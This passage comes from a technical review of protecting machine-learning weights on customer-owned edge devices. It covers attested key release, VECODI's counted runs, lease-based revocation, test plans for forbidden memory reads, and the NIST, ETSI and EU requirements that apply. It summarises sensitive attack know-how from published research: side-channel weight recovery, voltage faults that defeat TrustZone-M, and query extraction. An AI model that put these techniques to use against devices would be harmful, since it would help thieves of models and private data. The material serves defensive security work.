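The owner can also keep the decryption key on a server and release it only to a device that has proved which software it is running. *Offline Model Guard* (2020) did this for phones. An isolated program on the phone sends the owner an attestation report that contains the program's public key. The owner combines that key with a nonce, a number used only once, to derive a model key for that program and that version of the model.

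The phone can keep the encrypted model in ordinary storage. If the user's license expires, the vendor stops sending the key. Because each version has a different nonce, the current key can't open an old copy of the model, which prevents rollback.

In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, a realm also attests before it receives the model, and it starts from a public image that a trusted verifier has checked.

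#### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for this kind of key release. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the process:

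1. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign the manifest. It lists the approved versions of the inference software by their measurements, or cryptographic fingerprints.
2. The inference software requests the key, and the key service replies with a single-use challenge.
3. The device's hardware signs evidence that contains the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key.
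4. The service checks the evidence and compares the measurement with the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key.

The last step prevents an attacker from passing off someone else's evidence as their own, because only the software that created the temporary key can decrypt the reply. The service must also be set up in advance to use a particular manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could write a more permissive manifest, sign it and submit it with the request.

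The public demonstration and the specification's tests show that the software follows its own rules. When Siddique ran the demonstration, the service released a key to the approved software and refused one to a modified version. But the demonstration used synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no model weights or protected hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the service and the inference software ran in the same ordinary Python process. All 91 of the specification's tests pass, but they also rely on synthetic certificates, and they don't verify signatures from GPUs.

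OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. These are data-center machines, so the specification is still untested on phones and microcontrollers. An embedded device would need a realm, protected virtual machine or secure world that can produce equivalent evidence.

Approved software isn't necessarily safe. An approved inference program with a function for exporting weights can still export them after passing every check. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can also produce evidence that looks genuine.

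#### Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends two checks before releasing weights, keys or data. Attestation shows whether the device and its software are in an approved state. Provenance, a signed record of how a file was built and delivered, shows whether the model and its supporting files are trustworthy. Using only one check could leave a tampered model running on an approved device, or a genuine model on a compromised one.

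Microsoft would apply the same scrutiny to the system that built the model, because a compromised build system could sign a malicious file. It also counts accelerator drivers and DMA as part of the trusted computing base, so attesting only the inference program would miss some of the software and hardware that can read the weights. The guidance proposes an architecture but doesn't report any tests.

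### VECODI's signed and counted runs

Attested release controls which devices get the key, but a device that has the key could run the model without limit. VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues presented in June 2026, checks every run on the sensor itself. It adds a third environment, Shangri-La, to TrustZone-M's two worlds. Shangri-La occupies normal-world memory that the secure world opens while the model runs and closes between runs.

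At the factory, the model owner installs the inference code and the model in normal flash, with the secret layers (the last three in the prototype) encrypted. The secure world receives the decryption key, the owner's public key and a hash that identifies the code and model. A session then works as follows:

1. The model owner signs an authorization that contains a user's public key, the model's identifier and a maximum number of runs. The secure world verifies the signature and stores the rule.
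2. The ordinary firmware asks the secure world to prepare the model. The secure world checks that nobody has altered the code or model, decrypts the secret layers into normal RAM, and marks that memory as secure. Ordinary firmware can no longer read it.
3. For each run, the user signs a request that includes the next value of a usage counter. The secure world rejects the request if the signature is wrong, the counter value isn't higher than the last one, or the user has reached the limit.
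4. The secure world turns off interrupts, marks the memory as non-secure and starts the inference code. The code takes an image from the camera and classifies it.
5. When the code finishes, the secure world erases its temporary data, marks the memory as secure again, saves the new counter value and turns interrupts back on.
6. At the end of the session, the secure world erases the decrypted weights and returns the memory to the ordinary firmware.

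An attacker can't reuse an old request because its counter value is too low, and can't write a new one without the user's private key. Interrupts stay off in step 4 because the processor has only one core. If an interrupt started other firmware while the memory was open, that firmware could copy the weights.

The secure world can also sign a proof that covers the inference code, model, counter value, settings and result. Someone who relies on the sensor's result can check this proof without seeing the image. The proof shows that the approved code processed a camera image, but it doesn't show whether the camera was pointed at a real scene or a printed photograph.

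#### What VECODI costs

VECODI has 1,523 lines of trusted code, compared with 34,865 when the inference program runs in the secure world. VECODI's trusted code doesn't depend on the model, so a new classifier or camera driver requires no change to it.

| Operation | Who must approve it | Lines of trusted code | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize a user | Model owner, by signature | 264 | 457.03 ms |
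| Prepare the model | Nobody, but the code and model must match the stored hash | 576 | 76.57 ms |
| Run the model once | Authorized user, by signature | 451 | 1,161.76 ms |
| Erase the decrypted model | Nobody | 232 | 2.64 ms |

VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds per run, or 0.07%, compared with a version in normal memory that took 1,160.93 milliseconds. The comparison version followed a design that also authenticates requests, so the added time mainly covers switching the memory and related bookkeeping.

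A signed proof takes another 230.38 milliseconds, about a fifth of the inference time. Ten runs with proofs would take about 13.9 seconds, plus 0.54 seconds for authorization, preparation and cleanup. Shared secret keys would be faster than public-key signatures, but anyone able to check a proof could also forge one.

#### What VECODI assumes

Each run leaves the sensor unable to respond to interrupts for more than a second. A timer set to trigger every 10 milliseconds would be due about 116 times in that time. VECODI therefore doesn't suit a device that must control a motor or answer a radio while it classifies an image. The inference code can't use interrupts to receive camera data either, though Kiri and colleagues suggest an extension that would allow this.

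The inference code must not leak the weights. It can access both the decrypted model and ordinary memory, so a bug could copy the weights into ordinary memory. The secure world's keys and other services would still be safe, which is the main advantage of keeping the inference code outside the secure world. In the prototype, the secure world checks a single program that contains the camera driver and inference library. If that program called an unchecked routine in the ordinary firmware, an attacker who had altered the routine could read the weights.

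Turning off interrupts stops other code on the processor, but not a DMA transfer that compromised firmware has already set up. VECODI's bus filter blocks such transfers while the memory is secure, but the published algorithm has no step to stop them while the memory is open. An engineer who adopts the design should make the secure world stop or take over the DMA channels before each run.

VECODI does not claim to protect against physical attacks such as fault injection. Kiri and colleagues tried each kind of software attack once, including repeating an old request and exceeding the limit, and the device blocked them all. These tests show that the basic checks work, but they are far from a thorough search for flaws.

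The model owner has to choose how many answers the model may give, since enough answers can help someone copy the model without reading its weights. If the inference code classifies several images in one run, the counter that tracks answers has to count each image.

### Withdrawing access from an offline device

A model owner may want to revoke access because a customer has stopped paying, someone has stolen a device, or the inference code has a serious bug. If the device is online, the owner can send it a signed revocation order. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a TEE design that checks such an order, updates its access rules and produces a new attestation report showing the change. The code that erases the weights is part of the attested software, so the owner can confirm that the device has this code before sending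 the weights.

An offline device doesn't receive an order revoking access, and someone who wants to keep using the model can disconnect it on purpose. Microsoft therefore warns against relying on live revocation for disconnected devices, which have to enforce the rules locally. It recommends treating access as a lease that expires unless the device renews it with fresh evidence. The Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires inference software to stop answering and erase its key if it fails to renew its authorization in time. Siddique cautions that changing the program's recorded state to "expired" doesn't prove that it has erased the key from memory.

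The length of the lease is a compromise between revoking access quickly and letting devices work offline. With a 30-day lease, a customer could keep using the model for up to 30 days after the owner revoked access. A one-day lease would cut that to one day, but a remote sensor would stop working after a day without a connection. If stopping the model could endanger someone, the device needs a safe fallback for when the lease expires.

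Leases also require a clock that the user can't set back. Many small devices lose track of time when they lose power, so a count of runs can be more reliable. A sensor that classifies one image per minute makes 43,200 classifications in 30 days, and the owner could authorize that many at a time. At VECODI's speed, a dishonest customer could use them all in about 14 hours but couldn't get any more. The count has to survive a power cut, so the device has to write it to flash after each run. Microcontroller flash often lasts only about 10,000 erasures per page. If every update erased the same page, this sensor would reach that limit in a week, so the firmware has to spread the updates over a larger area.

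VECODI's published design lets the ordinary firmware undo a revocation by resubmitting an old authorization. If the owner authorizes 1,000 runs and later reduces the limit to 100, the firmware could submit the first authorization again and restore the limit of 1,000. The secure world would accept it because its signature is still valid and it has no sequence number to show that it is out of date. An old authorization could also restore a user whom the owner had replaced. The usage counter doesn't reset, so reusing authorizations can't allow more runs than the highest limit the owner ever signed. Numbering the authorizations and rejecting any number lower than the last would fix the problem. Kiri and colleagues tested repeated requests to run the model, but not repeated authorizations.

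Offline devices can receive new rules and models on a memory card or from a technician. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested such updates on a Raspberry Pi 5 with no network connection. The updates contained documents for a language model to consult, not weights, but a model file would need the same checks. A device that checked only signatures and hashes accepted six of nine attacks. It rejected all six when it also checked the version, expiry date, revocation status and compatibility with the rest of the system. Verifying an update took about 4.5 milliseconds.

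None of these checks detected a harmful update with a valid signature. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis signed a set of documents containing false information, then asked the system 30 questions it had previously answered correctly. The system got all 30 wrong, and 14 of its answers repeated the false information. A model owner should therefore test each new version before signing it, and require more than one person to approve the signature.

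## Leaks that memory protection does not stop

Access checks control who may read a memory address, but an attacker can learn about the weights or inputs in other ways. The attacker can take measurements of the chip while approved code runs the model, tap the wires to external memory, disturb the chip so that it never turns on its checks, or send the model many inputs and study the outputs. Most of these attacks require holding the device or being near it, but the last requires only permission to use the model.

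### Weights from power use, emissions and timing

A processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the data it processes, as does the running time of some code. Isolation doesn't change this, because the secure world runs on the same circuits as the normal world.

On the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller, the time for a floating-point multiplication depends on the numbers being multiplied, and ReLU takes longer for negative inputs than for positive ones. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) used these differences to recover the weights and inputs of small networks. In one example, they recovered a neuron's five weights and bias to within 1%, apart from a common factor of four that doesn't affect the sign of the result.

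Most later attacks combine many measurements, called traces. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how many bits the calculation would change in a register for each known input, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the traces. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) did this on a microcontroller. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the GPUs in Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) used emissions only to learn whether each ReLU received a positive or negative number, then calculated the weights from chosen inputs.

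| Study | Chip | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Maji and colleagues | ATmega328P, Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip | Weights and inputs of small networks |
| Casalino and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | 96% of the important weights among the first eight of each first-layer neuron |
| Coqueret and colleagues | STM32F767ZI | Copies of two whole networks that agreed with the originals on 88.4% and 93.2% of inputs |
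| Horvath and colleagues, 2023 | Jetson Nano | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2023 | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 weights from one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2026 | Jetson Orin Nano, using its matrix units | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network |

The attack on the STM32F767ZI is the most worrying for microcontrollers because it copied whole networks, including one with 1.7 million weights. But those networks used 32- or 64-bit numbers, and many sensors use 8-bit integers.

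The GPU attacks recovered much less of each model. On the Jetson Nano, recording up to 20 million traces took ten days, and calculating each weight then took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one computer, though an attacker could divide the work among many. *Kraken* reduced the average to about 100,000 traces by modeling all the threads that use a weight at the same time, but its attacker had to choose inputs that were mostly zero. The same researchers detected emissions through glass, from 100 cm away, while a desktop GPU ran a language model, but detecting such a signal is much easier than recovering weights from it.

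NPUs also leak information through their emissions. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey et al., 2025) applied a standard statistical test to Google's Edge TPU. A score above 4.5 indicates a leak, and one layer of an unprotected network scored 312. The test shows that emissions depend on the data but doesn't measure how many weights an attacker could recover.

#### Why complete recovery is still difficult

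In November 2026, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues examined in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* whether these attacks extend to complete, trained networks. In a simulation without measurement noise, an attacker needed 5,000 traces to copy an eight-layer network with its original accuracy and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. Even 200,000 traces were not enough for a 21-layer ResNet-18, whereas recovering an AES key took fewer than ten.

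Rounding is part of the reason. Between 8 and 16, neighboring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 1/128 apart. If the running sum is 9 and the next input is 0.01, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.001 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.002. Both sums round back to 9, so the two weights produce identical traces. ReLU also sets many of the inputs to deeper layers to zero, and a zero input gives a product of zero whatever the weight is.

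Qaiss and colleagues then added about as much noise as in *BarraCUDA* and simulated 12.24 million traces from a trained image classifier. The attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, but only 1.74% of the second's. *BarraCUDA* had done better partly because it used random weights and assumed the attacker already knew all the preceding values.

These results make stealing exact weights from an edge GPU look impractical for now. *Guess My Weight* (2026), another attack, still targets a single 32-bit weight. But a thief may not need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes far fewer traces, and that recovering a few layers reduces the data needed to retrain the rest. They did not test integer networks, which may be easier to attack.

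### Words from a language model's emissions

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered private text from a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model with about one billion weights. They placed a probe under the processor and recorded the last step of the calculation, which scores every token in the vocabulary. A classifier trained on such recordings identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was generating.

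A second version of the attack estimated the model's internal values and used them to rank all 128,256 tokens. For words missing from its training data, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. The attack also recovered the general meaning of prompts.

The conditions favored the attacker. The processor ran at a fixed speed, the sensitive word was always the second token of the reply, and the training and test recordings came from the same collection. An attacker would also have to place a probe on the victim's device while it was in use. Still, the attacker can train on another device, so an attack on inputs doesn't need millions of runs on the victim's device.

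### Constant-time code, masking and shuffling

Constant-time code performs the same steps for every value, so its running time does not depend on the value. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) cites a timing defense for a Cortex-M4 with an overhead of 2.8 to 11% in a layer of 4,096 neurons. That overhead is acceptable, but constant-time code can still leak data through power use and emissions. Coqueret and colleagues' attack worked against a constant-time ReLU.

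Masking splits each secret into random parts. To multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 3, a chip could split 7 into 20 and −13, calculate 60 and −39, and add them only at the end to get 21. It never handles the number 7, and it picks new parts for every run. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but this usually takes more traces. ReLU is harder to mask because the chip has to find the sign of a sum without adding its parts.

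The overhead of masking depends on the hardware. *MaskedNet* (2019) increased inference time on a special-purpose circuit from 3,192 to 7,248 cycles. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked an entire network and added only 3.5% to its running time, but took up 5.9 times the chip area. A company using an ordinary microcontroller can't add such circuits, and in their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues judged masking too demanding for the smallest devices.

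Shuffling adds less overhead. It performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight each part of a trace belongs to. *BlackJack* (2023) does this with a circuit that adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the area of a Cortex-M0+ chip. Shuffling increases the number of traces an attacker needs but doesn't remove the signal.

MACPruning, a defense that randomly skips calculations that matter little to the output, failed completely against an attack by Casalino and colleagues. The code took different paths for important and unimportant weights, and these paths looked different in the traces, so the researchers discarded the parts for unimportant weights. They argue that code without these branches would remain vulnerable because it would still never skip the important weights.

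Kurian and colleagues' defense, which works on an existing NPU, uses several trained versions of each layer and picks one at random for each run. With two versions, one layer's leakage score fell from 312 to 101. With eight very different versions, most of that layer scored below 4.5, but this test used a fifth as many traces. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so 4.5 would become about 10 with as many traces as the first test. The defense also made inference take 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, and the first layer, which handles the private input, still leaked.

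### Tapping external memory

TrustZone checks memory accesses on the chip but doesn't encrypt the data sent to DRAM. Someone who taps the wires between the chip and the DRAM can read the weights without making an access that TrustZone could block. Many phones stack the DRAM on top of the processor, which makes the wires hard to reach but leaves the data unencrypted.

With memory encryption, the chip creates a random key at startup, encrypts each block before sending it to DRAM, and decrypts it on return. The encryption also uses the block's address, so the same weights encrypt to different ciphertext at different addresses.

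An observer can still see which addresses the chip uses, when, and how often. Maji and colleagues describe how earlier researchers reconstructed two well-known image networks from memory-access patterns and timing, which was possible partly because the accelerator skipped zeros. If the cipher uses only the key and the address, the observer can also see whether a block has changed, because writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. As with encrypted flash, an attacker can also restore an old block if nothing checks its integrity.

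*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) builds encryption into an experimental accelerator. It uses the predictable order in which a network reads its weights to simplify the protection. Keeping the data confidential slowed inference by about 3%.

GuardiaNN, a different design with a similar name, suits chips without memory encryption. It keeps plaintext in on-chip memory, so external DRAM holds only ciphertext, according to a review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. As in STML, the inference program has to load and decrypt the model piece by piece.

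This works best for small networks. A language model uses nearly all its weights for every token, so the device would have to decrypt an 8 GB model again for each token. At TZ-LLM's decryption speed, a 200-token answer would take at least three minutes. A large model therefore needs encryption hardware that works as fast as the memory.

### Faults that turn off isolation

Voltage faults can disrupt isolation settings as well as readout protection. If a fault makes the sensor's processor skip the step that blocks access to the decrypted weights in normal RAM, the memory holding them stays accessible. The chip then allows reads of the weights because no active setting forbids them.

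The sensor's bus filter has its own settings, so ordinary code could read the weights only if both the region and the filter failed. A DMA transfer passes through only the filter, so an attacker who already controls the normal world might need only one well-timed fault to read the weights.

Adding more checks helps less than it seems, because an attacker can inject several coordinated voltage faults in one run. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi showed this at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They defeated TrustZone-M on four commercial chips, some with built-in countermeasures, and needed about a day on average to produce four successful faults in a row.

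If an attack needs four faults and each works once in 50 tries, an attacker who has to find all four at the same time would succeed about once in 6 million attempts. If the attacker can adjust each fault separately until it works half the time, the success rate rises to once in 16 attempts.

Designers can make that adjustment harder. Voltage detectors can reset the chip when the supply changes suddenly, and random delays make the right moment hard to find. Secure code can read back the isolation settings before it decrypts the weights. The device could also erase its model key after many unexpected resets, which would interrupt a long search for the right timing, but an unreliable power supply could then disable an honest customer's device.

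### Copying a model from its answers

In query extraction, a thief sends the model many inputs, using only permitted requests, and trains a copy on the answers. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two measures of success: accuracy, or how well the copy performs the task, and fidelity, or how often it gives the same answer as the original.

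In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues tested this on small 8-bit classifiers in June 2026. They sent each model 50,000 images and received only labels.

| Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize ten kinds of object | 84.3% | 83.0–84.4% | 82.7–83.8% |
| Detect whether a person is present | 85.6% | 69.6–72.0% | 79.4–82.1% |

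The object classifier's copy was as accurate as the original, but the person detector's was much worse. Using images from the original's training data and starting the copies from public pretrained models made the attack easier. The queries saved the attacker from labeling the images, but the attacker still had to collect them.

Asking the 50,000 questions took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board. At one inference every 1.16 seconds, the sensor would need about 16 hours to answer them.

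A thief can't recover the sensor's exact weights from labels that quickly. Each label is one of ten options, so it carries at most 3.3 bits, and 50,000 labels carry at most about 20 KB. The classifier's weights take up 76 KB. If the weights can't be compressed, a thief would need at least 188,000 labels, which would take two and a half days to collect, and real attacks would need many more. Mathematical attacks have recovered nearly exact weights from small networks, but Qaiss and colleagues note that these attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic.

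A usage limit, such as VECODI's counter, counts a thief's runs of the model the same way as a customer's. A sensor that classifies one image a minute reaches 50,000 runs in 35 days of normal use. A limit of 1,000 runs would stop the tested attack on one sensor, but it would also stop the sensor after less than 17 hours of normal use. A thief with 50 such sensors could still collect 50,000 answers. Returning only labels doesn't stop the attack either, because the attack needed only labels.

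A limit on the number of runs can do more against side channels. Collecting 12.24 million traces at the sensor's speed would take 164 days, and a limit of 50,000 runs would end the collection early. The same limit may not stop an attack on a microcontroller, whose signals are usually clearer than a GPU's.

### Which leaks matter for which product

For a cheap sensor, query extraction matters most. In Huckelberry and colleagues' 2024 survey, query extraction and side-channel attacks both have a severity score of 4.2 out of 10, but query extraction needs only a few hours and simple electronics, while a side-channel attack needs measuring equipment and expertise. The sensor has no external DRAM to tap. Fault attacks matter mainly if one device's key would open many others, so giving each device its own key is more worthwhile than masking. If a competitor could train a similar classifier from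 public images, none of these attacks may be worth preventing.

On a phone, the owner's data matters as well as the weights. Someone who steals a running phone might try to read its DRAM, so memory encryption is worth having. The Raspberry Pi attack is a concern for devices that stay in public places, but an attacker has little chance to attach a probe to a phone in its owner's pocket. The phone's owner can query a model for weeks, so a vendor should assume that others can imitate a small classifier. The classifier results don't show how many queries it would take to copy a large language model.

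A high-value industrial model has to withstand all four kinds of attack, because a competitor could buy the machine and spend months on it in a laboratory. The manufacturer should start with memory encryption and a chip tested against multiple faults, then add shuffling or masking where the hardware supports it. After seeing *BarraCUDA*, Nvidia advised customers to prevent physical access, which a manufacturer can't do once it has sold the machine. If losing the model would threaten the business, the manufacturer should keep the model's most valuable part on a server and limit queries to it.

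## Testing the protection and meeting the standards

One wrong setting on the shipped units can expose the weights, even if the design includes every protection it needs. An assessor therefore attempts each read that the design is meant to block on finished units and records whether it succeeds.

### Preparing the test units

The test units need the same fuses, keys, boot code and secure firmware as customers' devices. A locked unit runs only signed software, so the assessor can't install their own program to attempt forbidden reads. The manufacturer can sign such a program for the normal world and restrict it to the test units' serial numbers. Without that restriction, anyone who obtained the program could run it on a customer's device.

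The assessor also needs a way to recognize the weights. The model owner can supply a signed test model with a marker in one layer, such as a random 16-byte sequence. The chance of that sequence appearing by accident anywhere in 8 GB of memory is less than one in 10^28. An NPU compiler may break up the marker, so the assessor should record some byte sequences from the compiled model too. For private data, the assessor can run a known image or prompt on a development unit and save the activations and KV cache entries to search for later.

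A copy that the device has compressed or lightly scrambled would escape these searches, so finding nothing doesn't prove that no readable copy exists.

Every test also needs a control, because a read can fail for a reason unrelated to the protection, such as a mistyped address. The assessor first runs the test on a unit with the protection turned off, where the read should return the marker, and then repeats it on the production unit.

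### The forbidden reads

The assessor should attempt the memory reads below when the model is idle, loading, running and finished, since some designs allow reads in one of these states and block them in another.

| Reader or route | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Another app, or an unprivileged library | Open the model file; read an address that holds weights | The system denies access to the file; the memory read causes a fault |
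| Kernel, or privileged normal-world firmware | Read the same address | A fault, and no data |
| DMA device | Copy weights into an ordinary buffer, including with a transfer set up before the run begins | An error or zeros; no marker in the buffer |
| Debug port | Connect to the unit; read flash and every block of RAM | No connection, or a blocked read |
| Authorized user | Repeat an old request; exceed the usage limit; resubmit an old authorization | No answer from the model, and no change to the stored limit |
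| Unapproved program | Call the model; request its key from altered firmware | No answer and no key |
| Old or altered files | Install the previous firmware; change one bit of the model file | The device rejects both |
| Next program to use the RAM | Reset the unit during inference, then search memory | No marker and no private data |
| Support staff | Crash the inference program, then search the crash dump and logs | No marker and no private data |
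| Person who can read the storage | Search it after the first launch, including the NPU compiler's cache | Only ciphertext |
| Next job on the accelerator | Read the accelerator's internal memory after an inference | No activations |

Some bus filters return zeros for a blocked read instead of reporting an error. Before each DMA test, the assessor should fill the destination buffer with a known pattern to distinguish a blocked transfer from one that never ran.

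One refusal is weak evidence against an intermittent failure. If 1% of resets left weights in RAM, ten trials would miss the problem about 90% of the time, since 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90. The assessor would need 299 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Single trials like VECODI's can check a rule's logic, but they are too few to check its timing.

If one camera in a hundred left the factory with its debug port open, testing a sample of ten would probably miss the fault. The production line should therefore check automatically that the debug port is locked on every unit.

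Tests that erase or permanently lock a unit come last. Measuring emissions and injecting faults require a specialist laboratory, so a company usually orders those tests only for products that face such attacks.

### Common configuration failures

Many failures come from settings that developers needed during testing and forgot to change. Vakulenko lists five life-cycle modes that Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) defines for a chip: assembly, test, factory provisioning, provisioned and debug. The debug port works only in debug mode, which only an authorized party can turn on. A shipped unit should be in provisioned mode. The assessor should check the unit itself, because the factory's records show only what the production line was supposed to do.

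| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The device still trusts a development key | It accepts a file signed with that key |
| Units share a key that should differ | A wrapped key copied from one unit works on another |
| The factory never turned on the debug lock | A debugger connects to a finished unit |
| The firmware configured the SAU but not the bus filter | A processor read fails, but a DMA copy succeeds |
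| SELinux is in permissive mode, which only reports violations | The log records a denial, but the read succeeds |
| Nobody raised the rollback counter | The previous firmware starts normally |
| The key server accepts evidence from development units | An unlocked unit receives the model key |
| The release version still contains debugging code | The test prompt appears in a log |
| The NPU compiler saves its output unencrypted | The marker appears in storage after the first launch |

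Development keys are easy to miss because the device stores only a public key or its hash, which looks the same whether the private key is secret. Some secure-boot software comes with example keys that anyone can download. The assessor should sign a harmless file with each development and example key and check that the device rejects all of them.

### NIST's security controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalog of controls that US federal agencies and many companies use. Five of these controls closely match the tests above.

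| Control | What it requires | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | The system enforces approved authorizations for logical access | Refused file reads, unapproved calls and over-limit requests |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Each person and program has only the access it needs | The network library can't read the model; the inference service can |
| SC-4, Information in Shared System Resources | One user's data doesn't reach another through a shared resource | Clean RAM after a reset; clean accelerator memory |
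| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | The system protects stored data | Only ciphertext in flash and in the NPU cache |
| SC-39, Process Isolation | Each process runs in its own separate domain | Faults when one process reads another's memory |

AC-3 covers logical access, meaning access through the system itself. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalog, applications and services can enforce these rules, and so can the operating system. An inference service that checks each caller can therefore count toward AC-3. A separate family of controls covers physical access, mostly to buildings and equipment rooms. Those controls don't help when a customer takes the device home, so the manufacturer has to rely on encryption and debug locks.

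The SC-4 control matches the LeftoverLocals flaw almost exactly. According to CSF Tools' *SC-4*, it stops a current user from obtaining a previous user's information, even in encrypted form, after the system has taken back a shared resource.

A phone could meet SC-39 with ordinary process isolation and still expose the weights to an attacker who controls the kernel. An assessor should therefore report the control and which potential readers of the memory each test covered.

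According to STIG Viewer, SI-16, "Memory Protection", concerns unauthorized code execution. Its examples are data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running data as code, and address randomization, which makes the location of code hard to predict. The control's title is misleading for this purpose, because a device could satisfy SI-16 even if every app on it could read the weights.

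SI-16 still helps indirectly, because an attacker often has to run code inside a program before using that program's access to the model. MITRE's *MID 004*, an entry in a catalog of defenses for embedded devices, says this kind of memory hardening hinders such attacks but that no single technique stops every exploit.

### The unfinished AI overlays

An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls that NIST or another body selects and adapts for one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI. The outline proposes including AC-3, SC-28, SC-39 and CA-8, which covers penetration testing.

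The outline also contains sample text for AC-6, which suggests giving inference services their own identities and limiting each service account to specific datasets and model files. Sample text for another control, SC-7(10), calls for protections and tests against the exfiltration of deployed models.

SC-4 and SI-16 apply even though the outline doesn't list them, because NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that an organization has already adopted the catalog's "moderate" baseline, which contains both. The outline's two examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, involve models on an organization's own premises or in a third party's cloud. Neither involves a model on hardware that a customer owns, so an assessor of embedded devices would have to adapt the overlay further.

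The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to between April and June 2026, with final versions in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft after the outline when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. NIST renamed the project in that update, without changing any controls, because an executive order of September 29 directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

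The outline links its controls to attacks in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but in November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition and invited comments until December 18. The agency has also begun revising SP 800-213A, its catalog of security requirements for connected devices. For now, an assessor should cite the SP 800-53 controls directly and treat the outline as advice.

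### ETSI EN 304 223

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard for AI security. ETSI, a European standards organization, adopted it on December 8, 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

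| Provision | What it asks for | Evidence for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers shall protect weights that could be confidential, in proportion to the risk | List of readers and results of the forbidden reads |
| 5.2.2-1 | Developers and operators shall identify suitable access controls for models and data | Table of rights for each person and program |
| 5.2.2-2 | Developers who offer an API to outsiders shall limit attacks through it, for example with rate limits | Refused over-limit requests |
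| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers shall release cryptographic hashes of model components that they share | Matching hash on the device |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers shall test models and systems before release | Completed test plan |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers should check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model | Query-extraction test |
| 5.4.2-1 | Operators shall log system and user actions | Log entries for the refused requests |
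| 5.5.1-2 | Developers and operators shall securely delete data and configuration details when they retire a system | Search of memory and storage after deletion |

The standard doesn't specify which mechanisms count as proportionate. A developer might claim that encrypting the file is enough, even if root can read the plaintext in RAM. An assessor can use the results of the forbidden reads to judge that claim against the attackers the product faces.

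Logging can conflict with privacy, because a log that includes prompts or images is another copy of the private data. A log should record which program made a request, when it did so and whether the device refused, but leave out the prompt or image.

ETSI also recommends that independent testers do the security testing and that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again. A separate specification, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance.

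### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since September 11, 2026. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) notes that the reporting duty includes problems in products already on the market.

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives these deadlines:

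- An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it.
- A final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

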